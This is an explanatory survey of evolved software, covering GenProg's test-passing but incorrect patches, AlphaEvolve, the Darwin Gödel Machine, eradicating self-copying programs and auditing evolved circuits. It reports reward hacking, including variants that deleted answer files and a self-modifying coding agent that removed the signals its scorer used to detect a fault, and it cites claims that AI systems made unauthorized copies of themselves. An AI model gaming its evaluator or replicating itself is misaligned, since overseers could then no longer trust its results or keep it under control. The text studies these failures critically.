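GenProg repaired bugs in 16 C programs, taking about six minutes on average. In a larger experiment, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs (*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, 2012). According to SIGEVO's *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014), the programs totaled 5.1 million lines of code, and a successful repair took 96 minutes and cost $7.32 on average.

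### Patches that passed without fixing anything

Lehman and colleagues describe how researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The researchers' tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. A test that also checked whether the output contained the same numbers as the input would have rejected this patch.

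In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One variant deleted the files when it ran. The fitness function gave a perfect score when it found no files, so every variant then scored perfectly, though still broken. In a third project, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and used none. Better fitness functions, or bans on certain behavior, eventually led to real repairs.

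Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, counted how common such patches are. They examined the patches behind GenProg's published results and the patches from two other systems, AE and RSRepair, the latter of which searches at random. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output on every test, and correct if the patch fixed the defect.

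| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Plausible, and equivalent to a single deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 of 105 | 2 of 24 | 3 of 105 |

(A deletion here includes inserting a command that leaves a function or the program early. In 36 of the 105 cases, the developers had deliberately changed what the program did, so there was no bug to fix.)

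Of GenProg's 414 patches, 304 failed the tests they were supposed to have passed, all of them for two programs. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program ended normally, not whether the image was right, which let through 137 bad patches. The other 167 were for the interpreter of the language PHP. (The paper also gives a lower figure for PHP, but 167 fits its totals.) The script that ran PHP's tests was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched interpreter, so a patch could affect its own test results. GenProg also ignored the part of the result that records a crash, so a patch that made the interpreter crash while running the test script counted as a pass.

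Most of the plausible patches failed because they deleted the faulty feature instead of fixing it. Often the test that exposed the bug was the only one that used the feature, so deleting the feature was enough to pass. In libtiff, the bug was in a check meant to prevent integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it. The patches removed the check, which brought back a known security hole that let attackers run their own code. Other patches left programs unable to do standard jobs, such as decompressing files.

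Deleting code is sometimes the right fix, as it was for both defects that GenProg repaired correctly. Qi and colleagues therefore built Kali, which only removes or bypasses code. GenProg's evolutionary search did no better than Kali on the benchmark's 105 defects. Kali found correct patches for three defects and plausible ones for 27, compared with two and 18 for GenProg.

Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct repairs. Qi and colleagues corrected the faulty scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them incorrect. After they added tests for those two defects as well, GenProg produced no patches.

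One possible reason is that GenProg's edits could rarely express a correct patch. A later system, SPR, could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could do so for only three of those. The test scores also gave selection little guidance. Most defects had only one failing test, so a partial repair scored no higher than the original faulty program. Lenski's Avida populations had the same difficulty when he rewarded only EQU, and none evolved it.

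### The reply, and later repair systems

The GenProg researchers accepted part of this. On the download page for their collection of bugs, UMass' *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, they say that some of the test suites are inadequate for strong claims about correctness, and that libtiff's is particularly weak. They also thank Qi and colleagues and link to their corrected tests. Le Goues et al. explain in *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs* (2015) that the researchers had deliberately kept PHP's own setup for running its tests, to stay close to what PHP's developers intended.

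But in their 2025 retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues argue that it is too restrictive to judge a patch by comparing it with the developer's own fix, because there are many ways to fix any bug. For example, GenProg stopped an attack on the directory server OpenLDAP by deleting a faulty loop that checked large request tags. The server could then handle only tags up to 127, but OpenLDAP defines only 30, so the limit had no effect in practice.

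The researchers also defend some patches that remove a function. One patch closed a security hole in a web server but disabled the replacement of single characters in text. When they replayed 12,000 recorded PHP requests, the share of responses that changed was not statistically different from zero. If a hole is severe and nobody is available to fix it properly, losing a function that hardly anyone uses may be a good trade.

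These are reasonable defenses of particular deletions, but they don't apply to most of the 104. For every plausible patch they called incorrect, Qi and colleagues had a test that it failed, so they were not rejecting patches merely for differing from the developers' code. They also say the right behavior was clear in every case. The OpenLDAP example depends on somebody knowing that there are only 30 tags, since the patch would have passed the same tests if there had been 200.

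Later systems changed both the edits they tried and how they chose among them. Prophet ranked candidate patches using what it had learned from a large database of programmers' changes to open-source projects, and it produced correct patches for 14 of the 105 defects. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces* (2016) suggests that GenProg could never have found the correct patches that SPR and Prophet found, however long it ran. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) describes other researchers' attempts to filter out bad patches, either by generating extra tests or by predicting correctness from the patch itself.

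Researchers now usually count plausible and correct patches separately. For *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025), two people inspected every plausible patch by hand. The paper defines precision as the number of bugs with a correct patch divided by the number with a plausible one. By this measure, GenProg and Kali each scored 11 percent on the 105 defects (2 of 18 and 3 of 27, respectively).

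A wrong patch does less harm when a programmer reviews it first. Le Goues and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which correct suggestions greatly improved programmers' chances of fixing a bug, while suggestions that merely passed the tests reduced those chances by a smaller amount. They also note that developers once had little patience for tools that raised false alarms, but now seem willing to accept slightly wrong suggestions from language models and correct them.

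### AlphaEvolve

GenProg could only rearrange statements already in the program, but a language model can write new ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, combines a language model that edits programs with an evaluator that scores them. The user describes the problem in words and supplies the evaluator and a simple starting program.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to encryption code and describes how it evolves programs. AlphaEvolve draws programs from a database and gives them to a language model along with a prompt. The model proposes changes, and AlphaEvolve compiles and scores the results. Only correct programs with high scores go back into the database. To keep the programs varied, AlphaEvolve can divide them into separate populations, called islands, or, like Digital Red Queen, use MAP-Elites.

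AlphaEvolve's reported successes include better data center scheduling, faster matrix multiplication code and improved circuit designs, according to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025). *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports new mathematical constructions and cites work that used AlphaEvolve to prove limits on how well any efficient algorithm can approximate certain hard problems.

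Mathematics suits this method because an evaluator can often check the answer directly. Suppose the task is to fit ten circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The evaluator checks that none of the 45 pairs overlaps and that no circle crosses a side of the square, then adds up the radii. An arrangement that passes is valid no matter how strange the program that found it. The Lincoln Labs sorting program was different because users needed the program itself, and it had to work on lists that nobody had tested.

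Even so, a good evaluator can be hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring until the system produced valid solutions. The Lincoln Labs researchers had a similar difficulty, as they had not thought to require that a sorted list still contain the original numbers.

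### What the edits contribute

AlphaEvolve is not open source, so outsiders have mostly studied open systems built on the same idea. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's results on five of nine benchmarks. But its developers ran the comparisons themselves and used published figures for AlphaEvolve, so the two systems may have had different computing budgets.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined the search process instead of the final scores. They recorded 121 runs of four open systems on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. Each run lasted 100 iterations, and the runs produced 10,672 different programs in total. A language model labeled every edit by type.

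The most common type of edit was a change to numerical settings. Edits that brought in an outside software library, made the code more efficient or changed its overall structure were rarer but the most likely to raise the score. The result for outside libraries is the least certain, because that was the only label on which the language model and a human checker did not agree well.

The researchers also found that about 30 percent of the lines added during a search were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. Some repetition is expected because programs share many stock lines, but this happened throughout nearly every run. A language model given a similar program and a similar request may write the same code again, so deleting a piece of code once may not keep it out of such a population.

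These programs did not bloat as Langdon's did. The best program was typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program on the mathematical tasks, and about the same length on the programming tasks. Lineages were also short, with a median of six steps from the starting program to the best one in mathematics and four in programming, whereas EQU took 111 steps to appear in Lenski's traced lineage. A person could read four or six edits in an afternoon, although a single edit may rewrite the whole program.

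Programs with high scores did not always do well on new tests. The competitive programming tasks had a public score, which guided the search, and a private set of tests. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the best programs on the private tests, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted (adapted to the public tests at the expense of performance elsewhere) on at least 30 percent of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 despite a better public score. The check covered only 30 combinations of system and problem, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, it showed that code written by a language model can have the same weakness that Qi and colleagues found in GenProg's patches.

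### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Whereas AlphaEvolve improves programs that do other jobs, the Darwin Gödel Machine improves the program that makes the improvements. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical proposal for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

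The evolving program is a coding agent, which lets a language model read, write and run code. Evolution changes the Python code around the model, including the agent's tools, its instructions and the way it organizes its work, while the model stays fixed. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

Each iteration works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
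2. The parent examines the records of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

An agent that can no longer edit code is a dead end, like an Avida organism that cannot copy itself.

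The system favors parents with high scores and few children. In a simplified version of the rule, an agent's chance of being picked is proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 50 percent of the tasks and has nine children gets 50 ÷ 10 = 5. One that solves 30 percent and has one child gets 30 ÷ 2 = 15, so the system picks it three times as often. No agent's chance falls to zero, and a mediocre agent can still have excellent descendants.

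After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the figure rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Agents gained better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs, and a step for reviewing their own proposed solutions.

Two comparisons support the design. Progress was slower when the original agent wrote all the modifications, and when each new agent had to build on the latest one instead of on any agent in the archive. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 30 points, although choosing the highest-scoring of about 80 agents favors lucky ones. Zhang and colleagues also report that the new features helped with other language models and tasks.

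An agent that can edit its own code may also be able to edit whatever its score depends on. In a side experiment, the researchers scored agents on how well they corrected a particular fault. One agent got a high score by removing the signs that the scoring code used to detect the fault, without correcting the fault itself. The system kept each agent's code and a record of its parent, so the researchers could find where the score jumped and read the change that caused it.

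A lineage record is most useful for catching cheating when the score jumps enough to make someone look, because a gain of one or two points resembles ordinary progress. The agents must also be unable to alter the record in the way that GenProg's variants could alter the files that held the correct answers.

### Later self-improving agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its own archive or its rule for choosing parents. Several later systems relax such limits or change the rule. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates agents by how well their descendants score. Suppose agent A scores 50 percent but its descendants average 40, while agent B scores 30 and its descendants average 55. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favor B, whereas a rule based on the agents' own scores would favor A.

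The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools in the middle of a task, without a separate round of testing between writing a new tool and using it. Hyperagents, another 2026 system, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that they improved across several domains. This ability makes it more important to keep the evaluator out of the agents' reach.

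The evidence for these systems is weaker than the evidence on GenProg. The developers themselves reported most of the gains, and no one has yet checked a large set of evolved agents, as Qi and colleagues checked the patches, to see which changes did what the developers claimed.

### Readable code with unreliable descriptions

Code that a language model has evolved is much easier to read than an Avida organism or one of Langdon's trees. It has descriptive names, comments and a conventional layout. But selection does nothing to keep the names and comments accurate, as with Digital Red Queen's warriors. If a language model had made the Lincoln Labs repair, it might have written this:

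```python
def sort_numbers(numbers):
    """Return the numbers in ascending order."""
    return []
```

The function would pass the original tests, but its name and description would both be false. Any reader would notice this in three lines of code, but one who trusted the description could easily miss it in a 300-line program that returned an empty list only under some rare condition.

A language model usually writes a comment along with the edit, before anyone has run the code, so the comment is a prediction of what the edit will do. If the program scores well for some other reason, it survives with the comment attached. For instance, a comment might describe a new search method as the source of an improvement that came from changing 0.1 to 0.13 on the same line. Pelleriti and colleagues built tools to separate such causes by removing parts of a program or by adjusting its numbers without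 changing its structure. On the mathematical tasks, the best programs typically ended with 1.7 times as many numerical constants as they started with, and even a good name for a constant does not explain its value.

People can also find code easy to work with and fail to notice that it is wrong. An earlier study found that programmers answered maintenance questions about GenProg's patches as accurately as questions about human-written patches, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues replied that most of the patches simply deleted code, which would make them easy to maintain, and that they saw no sign that any of the programmers had realized the patches were incorrect.

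Nobody knows how often the comments in evolved code are wrong. Pelleriti and colleagues measured something simpler, whether a language model and a person reading the same edit agreed on what kind of change it was. The model and the person chose exactly the same set of labels for 74.5 percent of a sample of 200 edits.

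## Removing evolved programs

Removing an evolved program can mean wiping the machine, deleting only the evolved programs while everything else keeps running, or preventing the same programs, or new ones that do the same thing, from appearing later. In a sealed simulator such as Tierra, wiping is easy, selective deletion is hard, and preventing a return may require changing the simulator's rules.

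### Wiping the machine

Tierra's organisms are only data to the real computer. According to Ray, they are no more of a threat to it than a database or a word processor's text file. The operator can stop them by closing the simulator, without finding or recognizing any of them.

Stopping a program does not destroy it. Spafford (1994) points out in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* that a computer virus, unlike a living organism, can be taken apart and put back together and will work again. If the simulator has saved the soup to disk, anyone who loads the file can resume the population from that point. Removing the population completely means deleting saved files and backups too, and in the networked version of Tierra that Ray planned, it would mean doing this on every participating computer.

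Containment also requires that no other program execute the organisms' code. Spafford says a virus cannot spread through pure data, but he adds that some text files and spreadsheets contain sequences that applications execute as commands. An organism is harmless data only if the simulator alone interprets it and gives it no way to change real files or send messages.

Tierra's organisms exploited a flaw in their simulator to gain processor time, but the effects stayed inside the simulation. GenProg's programs ran as ordinary software that could change real files, and one of them deleted the files that contained the correct answers.

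### Deleting some programs and keeping the rest

Spafford notes that a detector can trivially catch every infected program by flagging all programs. Deleting everything it flagged would wipe the machine. It is harder to catch the infected programs without flagging too many clean ones. Suppose a network has ten million files, of which 1,000 are infected. A detector that finds all 1,000 but wrongly flags one clean file in 1,000 will also flag about 10,000 clean files, ten for every infected one.

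The operator of a simulator can pause it, so that nothing copies itself during the search, and can read every instruction in memory. But the operator still needs a rule for deciding what to delete. A search for a known genotype misses mutants. A test of what each program does can also fail, as Ofria discovered when his Avida organisms stopped copying themselves in the test environment.

Because Avida records descent, a better rule may be to find the first organism with the unwanted trait and delete all its descendants. This removes mutants whatever their code looks like, but it also removes any that have lost the trait, and it misses unrelated organisms that evolved the trait separately. The rule would be less reliable in Tierra, where parasites moved pieces of code between organisms, because an organism outside the deleted family might already have the code for the trait.

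Spafford describes three kinds of defense against viruses on ordinary computers. Activity monitors watch for suspicious actions. Scanners compare files with a list of sequences from known viruses. They are fast, but someone has to keep the list up to date, and a longer list is more likely to match harmless code. Integrity checkers calculate a short value from the contents of each file, store it, and later check whether the file still gives the same value. They detect any change, so they don't need to recognize the virus. However, they also report legitimate changes, and they miss infections that were already present when they stored the first value.

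Software on an infected computer may also read unreliable data. Some viruses of the time returned false information when a scanner tried to examine the disk. The operator of a simulator avoids this problem by reading the soup from outside.

### The chance of getting every copy

Suppose that there are N copies of a program and that a cleaner misses each one with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that it misses none is

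chance of complete removal = (1 − q)^N ≈ exp(−N × q)

With a million copies and a one-in-a-million chance (q) of missing each, the chance of removing every copy is about 37 percent, so even a cleaner this accurate usually leaves something behind. For a 99 percent chance of complete removal, q would have to be about one in 100 million.

Running a cleaner repeatedly could remove nearly all copies of an evolved program. A cleaner that misses one copy in 1,000 would miss only one in a billion after three passes, if the passes were independent and no copies reproduced in between. But cleaners often miss a copy for a reason, such as a mutation in the sequence they search for, and will miss it again on the next pass.

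The number of variants can matter more than the number of copies. A scanner with a 99.9 percent chance of recognizing any given sequence has the same chance of removing all of a million identical copies. If the population contains 1,000 variants that the scanner must recognize separately, the chance of removing every copy falls to 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent.

A cleaner avoids this problem if it responds to something all the variants share. In *Darwin Inside the Machines*, Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) point out that if copies of a virus look different but behave alike, a cleaner that detects that behavior can eliminate all of them. Tierra's hyper-parasites likewise exploited behavior that the parasites shared.

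Incomplete removal may still gain the operator a lot of time. Removing 99.99 percent of the copies leaves one in 10,000, and the population recovers after

log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 doublings

If a cleaner removes 99.99 percent of a population that doubles every hour, the population recovers in little more than half a day. But Spafford reported that the number of computers infected by viruses was roughly doubling every year. At that rate, recovery would take about 13 years. Removing 99.999 percent instead would delay recovery by only another 3.3 doublings.

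An operator who keeps cleaning can also eliminate a population without ever removing all of it at once. If a share s survives each cleaning and the survivors multiply by g before the next one, the population changes in each round by a factor of

s × g

If 1 percent of the copies survive each cleaning, the population shrinks as long as the survivors multiply by less than 100 before the next one. If they multiply by 50, the population halves each round, and a million copies fall to about one after 20 rounds.

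Epidemiologists use a similar threshold for R₀, the average number of new infections each case causes when nobody is immune. An outbreak cannot keep growing if R₀ is below one. In a 2026 article in *AI and Ethics*, Karl Ulrich of the University of Pennsylvania proposes limits, modeled on R₀, on how fast software may replicate.

### Cleaning as a selection pressure

These calculations assume that cleaning works equally well every time. It will not if some copies are harder to remove and pass this trait on to their offspring. Suppose that 1 percent of ordinary copies and 50 percent of resistant copies survive each cleaning, and that both kinds regrow equally fast. Each round then multiplies the ratio of resistant to ordinary copies by 50. If one copy in a million is resistant at the start, the results are as follows:

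| Cleaning | Resistant share beforehand | Copies removed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0001% | 99.0% |
| Second | 0.005% | 99.0% |
| Third | 0.25% | 98.9% |
| Fourth | 11% | 93.6% |
| Fifth | 86% | 57% |

Resistant copies are a majority after four rounds. An operator who tracked only the share of copies removed would see almost no change in the first three rounds, then a sharp drop. Only the proportions of ordinary and resistant copies have changed, while the cleaner and the programs are the same. If survivors multiply 50-fold between cleanings, a schedule that would halve a population of ordinary copies each round lets the resistant ones increase 25-fold.

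Cleaning does not create resistance in this example. If resistant copies occur at a rate of one in a million, a population of 10,000 probably contains none. A population of a million would contain about one, which would have a 50 percent chance of dying in the first cleaning. This is a good reason to clean early, while the population is small and has had fewer births that could produce a resistant mutant.

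Resistance may also slow copying, but a small slowdown does not help the operator much. If ordinary copies regrow a hundredfold between cleanings and resistant ones take 20 percent longer to double, the resistant copies regrow about 46-fold and become a majority after five rounds instead of four. Ordinary copies would keep up only if resistant ones took more than six times as long to double.

Using two cleaners that work in different ways is more promising. If one copy in a million resists the first cleaner and, for unrelated reasons, one in a million resists the second, only one in a trillion resists both. The operator should use them together, because if one is used until it fails, most of the remaining copies will already resist it when the other starts.

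In Ofria's experiment, deleting programs selected for variants that could avoid deletion. In Core War, programs that run many processes do well partly because they are hard to kill. Neither case shows how often removing programs would produce resistance elsewhere, since that depends on which variants the programs can produce.

### Stopping them from coming back

Even if an operator removes every copy of a program, the conditions that produced it may produce it again. In a soup of Tierra's ancestors, one particular bit flip can recreate the first parasite, and copiers can arise even in a soup of random bytes. Changing the rules can prevent this. Avida's organisms cannot run one another's code, so they cannot become parasites the way Tierra's did, but this also rules out Tierra's hyper-parasites and cooperating groups, which a researcher might have wanted to keep.

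Removed programs can also return from stored copies. Spafford wrote that viruses would remain a problem for many years even if nobody wrote another, because several hundred were already well established and there were enough infected computers and archived disks to keep them spreading. These viruses did not evolve, so a program can be very hard to eradicate even without evolving.

### Ray's warning and the brittleness of machine code

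Ray warned in 1991 that programs evolving in real machine code could be "difficult to eradicate." He was right about removal, because changing genotypes make exact searches less effective and produce more variants, some of which may survive cleaning and reproduce. It is much less certain that such programs could evolve in the first place, and Ray himself doubted it.

One of his first two reasons for using a virtual machine was the danger of viruses and worms, but he wrote that another reason, the brittleness of machine code, "potentially makes the first two moot". He also wrote in the paper that Core War programs, viruses and worms could replicate but "fortunately, not" evolve, and that they probably never would. His warning is therefore best read as a precaution in case he was wrong about brittleness.

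Later figures support his doubts. Iliopoulos and colleagues say that code for x86 processors, the kind in most personal computers at the time, tolerates only a fraction of a percent of mutations, while languages designed for digital evolution tolerate from several percent to tens of percent. They cite research suggesting that evolution works best when 10 to 40 percent of mutations are neutral.

The difference compounds with each mutation. Suppose a lineage must survive five mutations before it reaches an improvement. If 30 percent of mutations are harmless, the chance of surviving all five is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. If only 0.5 percent are harmless, the chance is about one in 320 billion.

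Iliopoulos and colleagues also reply to the objection that computer viruses would not have enough time to evolve. They note that a laboratory population of bacteria evolved the ability to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations, and say that computer viruses could go through that many within weeks. A program that copied itself once a minute would need 22 days. This answers the objection about time but not the one about brittleness, since faster copying helps little if almost every mutant is broken.

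They also argue that brittleness is not an absolute barrier, but this part of their paper is theoretical and includes no experiment with an evolving virus. Schulte's finding that ordinary programs often still work after edits to whole statements or instructions gives some reason to take the argument seriously.

### Computer viruses and evolution

Computer viruses are the obvious place to look for evolution outside the laboratory, because they copy themselves and antivirus software removes some kinds more effectively than others. Spafford also reports that some viruses for IBM-compatible computers had more than a dozen known variants, a few of which differed by only two or three instructions.

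He concludes that no virus had evolved in the usual sense. Programmers made the variants, often to avoid antivirus software. Polymorphic viruses change their own code as they copy themselves, but a person designed how they change, and the changes affect the code's structure but not what it does.

All these variants can defeat a search for an exact sequence, so whether they were designed or evolved may not matter to someone trying to delete them today. The distinction matters later, because a virus that evolved unaided could keep gaining abilities after its author had lost interest, while one that relied on people for new abilities would stop gaining them when people stopped writing them.

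Tierra's 80-instruction ancestor evolved without any special code for evolving, which weakens Spafford's argument that a virus able to evolve would have to be enormous, probably larger than the computer's operating system. The ancestor did depend on a virtual machine with an unusually forgiving language, so the brittleness of ordinary machine code is a better explanation than size for why viruses had not evolved.

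Selection can act on programs even when people write the variants. Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, compares 25 years of changes in malicious software to the replacement of one community of plants and animals by another. He attributes the changes partly to competition among malicious programs and partly to an arms race with antivirus software. Removing malware therefore influenced which kinds of program became common, but this is not evidence that the programs produced useful variations on their own.

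Some evidence suggests that viruses can change in unplanned ways. Spafford mentions two strains of a Macintosh virus that combined to produce infections unlike either original, though most of these infections could not spread further. He nevertheless says that programmers are the only source of change in viruses.

Iliopoulos and colleagues describe two stronger examples. In one, random damage to a nonessential part of a virus in the CIH family produced a version that could still copy itself but escaped most scanners. In the other, an error in Microsoft Word randomly corrupted viruses written in its macro language, creating thousands of variants. Word often ignored the damaged parts, so a variant could easily still work.

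The CIH variant meets the basic conditions for evolution because it copied itself, differed by chance from its parent, and survived scanners more easily because of that difference. But it did nothing its parent could not do, and there is no sign that further useful mutations followed. Spafford was wrong to rule out every source of change except programmers, but the variant is still far from being a lineage that accumulates new abilities.

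Iliopoulos and colleagues agree that self-evolving malicious software "has yet to appear", apart from a hint and some failed attempts. As far as they knew, people had designed all of the more than 700,000 new malicious programs created in 2007. They also suggest that an evolving virus might become harmless, as biological viruses often do, or that its variants might share features that a detector could find. All 914 of the shortest copiers in Avida contain the same three instructions, so such a detector would be easy to build there.

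Spafford's larger question was whether viruses are alive, and he decided that they are not. David Ackley of the University of New Mexico takes seriously the possibility that running software may itself be a kind of living system. Whether software is alive has little to do with how hard it is to remove. Ray's organisms, which he considered a form of life, stop when someone closes a program, but the viruses Spafford discussed could have lasted for years.

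### Claims about software in 2026

As of July 2026, there was no documented case of a program evolving open-endedly outside a laboratory system. Researchers still dispute whether any program has done so inside one. Recent debate is mostly about how close today's software has come and whether governments should act before it happens.

Ulrich argues that existing software is already evolving, because cloud platforms, open-source software and cryptocurrency incentives supply replication, variation and differential fitness. His three scenarios involve coding agents that modify themselves, companion chatbots that seek resources, and automated trading programs. None of the scenarios requires software with general intelligence. They show how populations of evolving software could arise, but they don't support the claim that such populations already exist.

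*Evolvable AI* (2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and people lose control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry calls these two cases domesticated and feral. An article on Human Progress explains that biologists define domestication by control over reproduction. It adds that house cats are therefore only partly domesticated, since most roam freely.

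By this standard, GenProg, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine are domesticated, because their users or designers choose the tests that determine which programs are copied. Tierra is harder to classify. Selection worked as it does in an ecosystem, because nobody chose which organisms would succeed, but Ray could still stop the whole population whenever he liked. An operator can therefore still be able to wipe the machine after giving up control over selection.

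Boudry thinks that *Evolvable AI* exaggerates how close the danger is. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) responds that AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and have exploited security weaknesses to make unauthorized copies. It concedes that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but says that it could lead to an ecosystem scenario. That would require copies to have heritable differences that affect how well they spread. Selection cannot act on identical copies, though they may still be hard to remove.

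Müller and colleagues also argue that regulators should plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, because waiting for certainty could be disastrous. This argument would have some force even if Boudry were right about the present, but it is not evidence that uncontrolled evolution has begun.

Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings is useful but too vague to regulate by. They want a standard assessment of whether a system can evolve enough to need controls on replication. This assessment could include s × g, which shows whether a population will grow or shrink under a given cleaning schedule. Regulators would need to measure it separately for different variants, because in the example above, an average taken before the third cleaning would still have looked excellent.

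## Auditing evolved code

In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved an electronic circuit that worked almost perfectly but that he could not fully explain. Anyone who audits an evolved program faces the same problem when trying to determine what it does and whether it will keep doing it in untested conditions.

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit evolved to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady high voltage for one and a low voltage, also steady, for the other. Thompson evolved it on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose components, called cells, can be rewired by software. He used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells, and 1,800 bits determined what these 100 cells did and how they connected. The circuit had no clock, and a signal passes through a cell in less than five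 billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long.

Thompson tested every candidate on the real chip. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. He then tried to find out which cells mattered. He ruled out about half of them by tracing every wired path to the output. Next he "clamped" cells, fixing their outputs at a constant value, and looked for the largest set he could clamp together without affecting the circuit's behavior.

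The working circuit had only 32 cells, and several of them had no connected path to the output. Clamping these cells still harmed performance, and clamping one of them caused severe problems even though no other cell used its output. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbors through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked across the temperature range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but became unreliable when Thompson heated it with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved it to a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent.

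Thompson and Paul Layzell later analyzed the circuit much more thoroughly. Whenever the input was high, the circuit settled into a fixed state and appeared to do nothing. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the input dropped, the output correctly reflected how long the input had been high. They measured power consumption, monitored internal signals and built a detector for very brief pulses, but found no activity that could have been keeping time. A computer simulation of the circuit did not work, and neither did a copy built from separate chips.

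Thompson and Layzell did explain most of what happened next. When the input drops, one part of the circuit starts to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the input was high. The other parts turn this brief difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie on or beside the paths between these parts and affect the signals' timing. They could not explain how the length of the high input changed the way the oscillation started, but guessed that an electrical charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere in the chip.

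An auditor can sometimes answer a practical question about an evolved circuit without fully explaining how it works. For example, a circuit might work for weeks and then suddenly change its behavior, which short tests would never reveal. Researchers could not fully explain one evolved circuit, but they found that every high input returned it to the same logical state. They concluded that such long-term faults were highly unlikely.

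Programs on a deterministic virtual machine are easier to study. Two instructions cannot affect each other through a power supply, and the same program with the same inputs always does the same thing. An auditor can inspect the memory without disturbing it, whereas connecting one of the chip's internal signals to an outside pin sometimes stopped the circuit from working. But a virtual machine can have unintended features, like the flaw that gave Tierra's organisms extra processor time. The auditor therefore has to study programs on the simulator they evolved in rather than rely on its manual.

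### Knockouts

As the EQU experiment in Avida showed, knocking out instructions one at a time misses those that can stand in for each other. Consider this program:

1. Set X to 0.
2. Set X to 0.
3. Add the input to X.
4. Output X.

Instructions 1 and 2 do the same job, so disabling either one alone changes nothing. Single knockouts would suggest that neither matters. But if both are disabled, the program adds the input to whatever X contained before. Even a test that disables both will miss this if X happens to start at 0.

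A program of n instructions has n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs to test, and still more triples:

| Instructions | Single knockouts | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 1,770 | 34,220 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

At one test per second, it would take almost six days to test every pair of instructions in a 1,000-instruction program, and more than five years to test every triple.

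An auditor who only wants to find hidden backups can skip most of these tests. Single knockouts showed that 25 of the 60 instructions in Lenski's program were unnecessary for EQU. Two instructions that back each other up must both be among those 25, which leaves 300 pairs to test. Disabling all 25 at once is also worthwhile, because if the program still performs EQU, that single test shows it can do so without any of them.

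Knockouts can also mislead about what a part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, researchers disabled a processor's transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still run several video games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped every game. Some of the rest stopped only one game when disabled. The researchers call the finding of a "Donkey Kong transistor" "grossly misleading", because the transistors perform simple operations, such as addition, that a particular game may need. People designed this processor, so knockouts would have this weakness even if evolved code were as orderly as human code.

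### Minimization

Minimization removes parts one at a time and restores any that turn out to be necessary. Thompson's search for cells to clamp worked this way. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it and measured performance. If performance fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise, it left the cell clamped and tried another.

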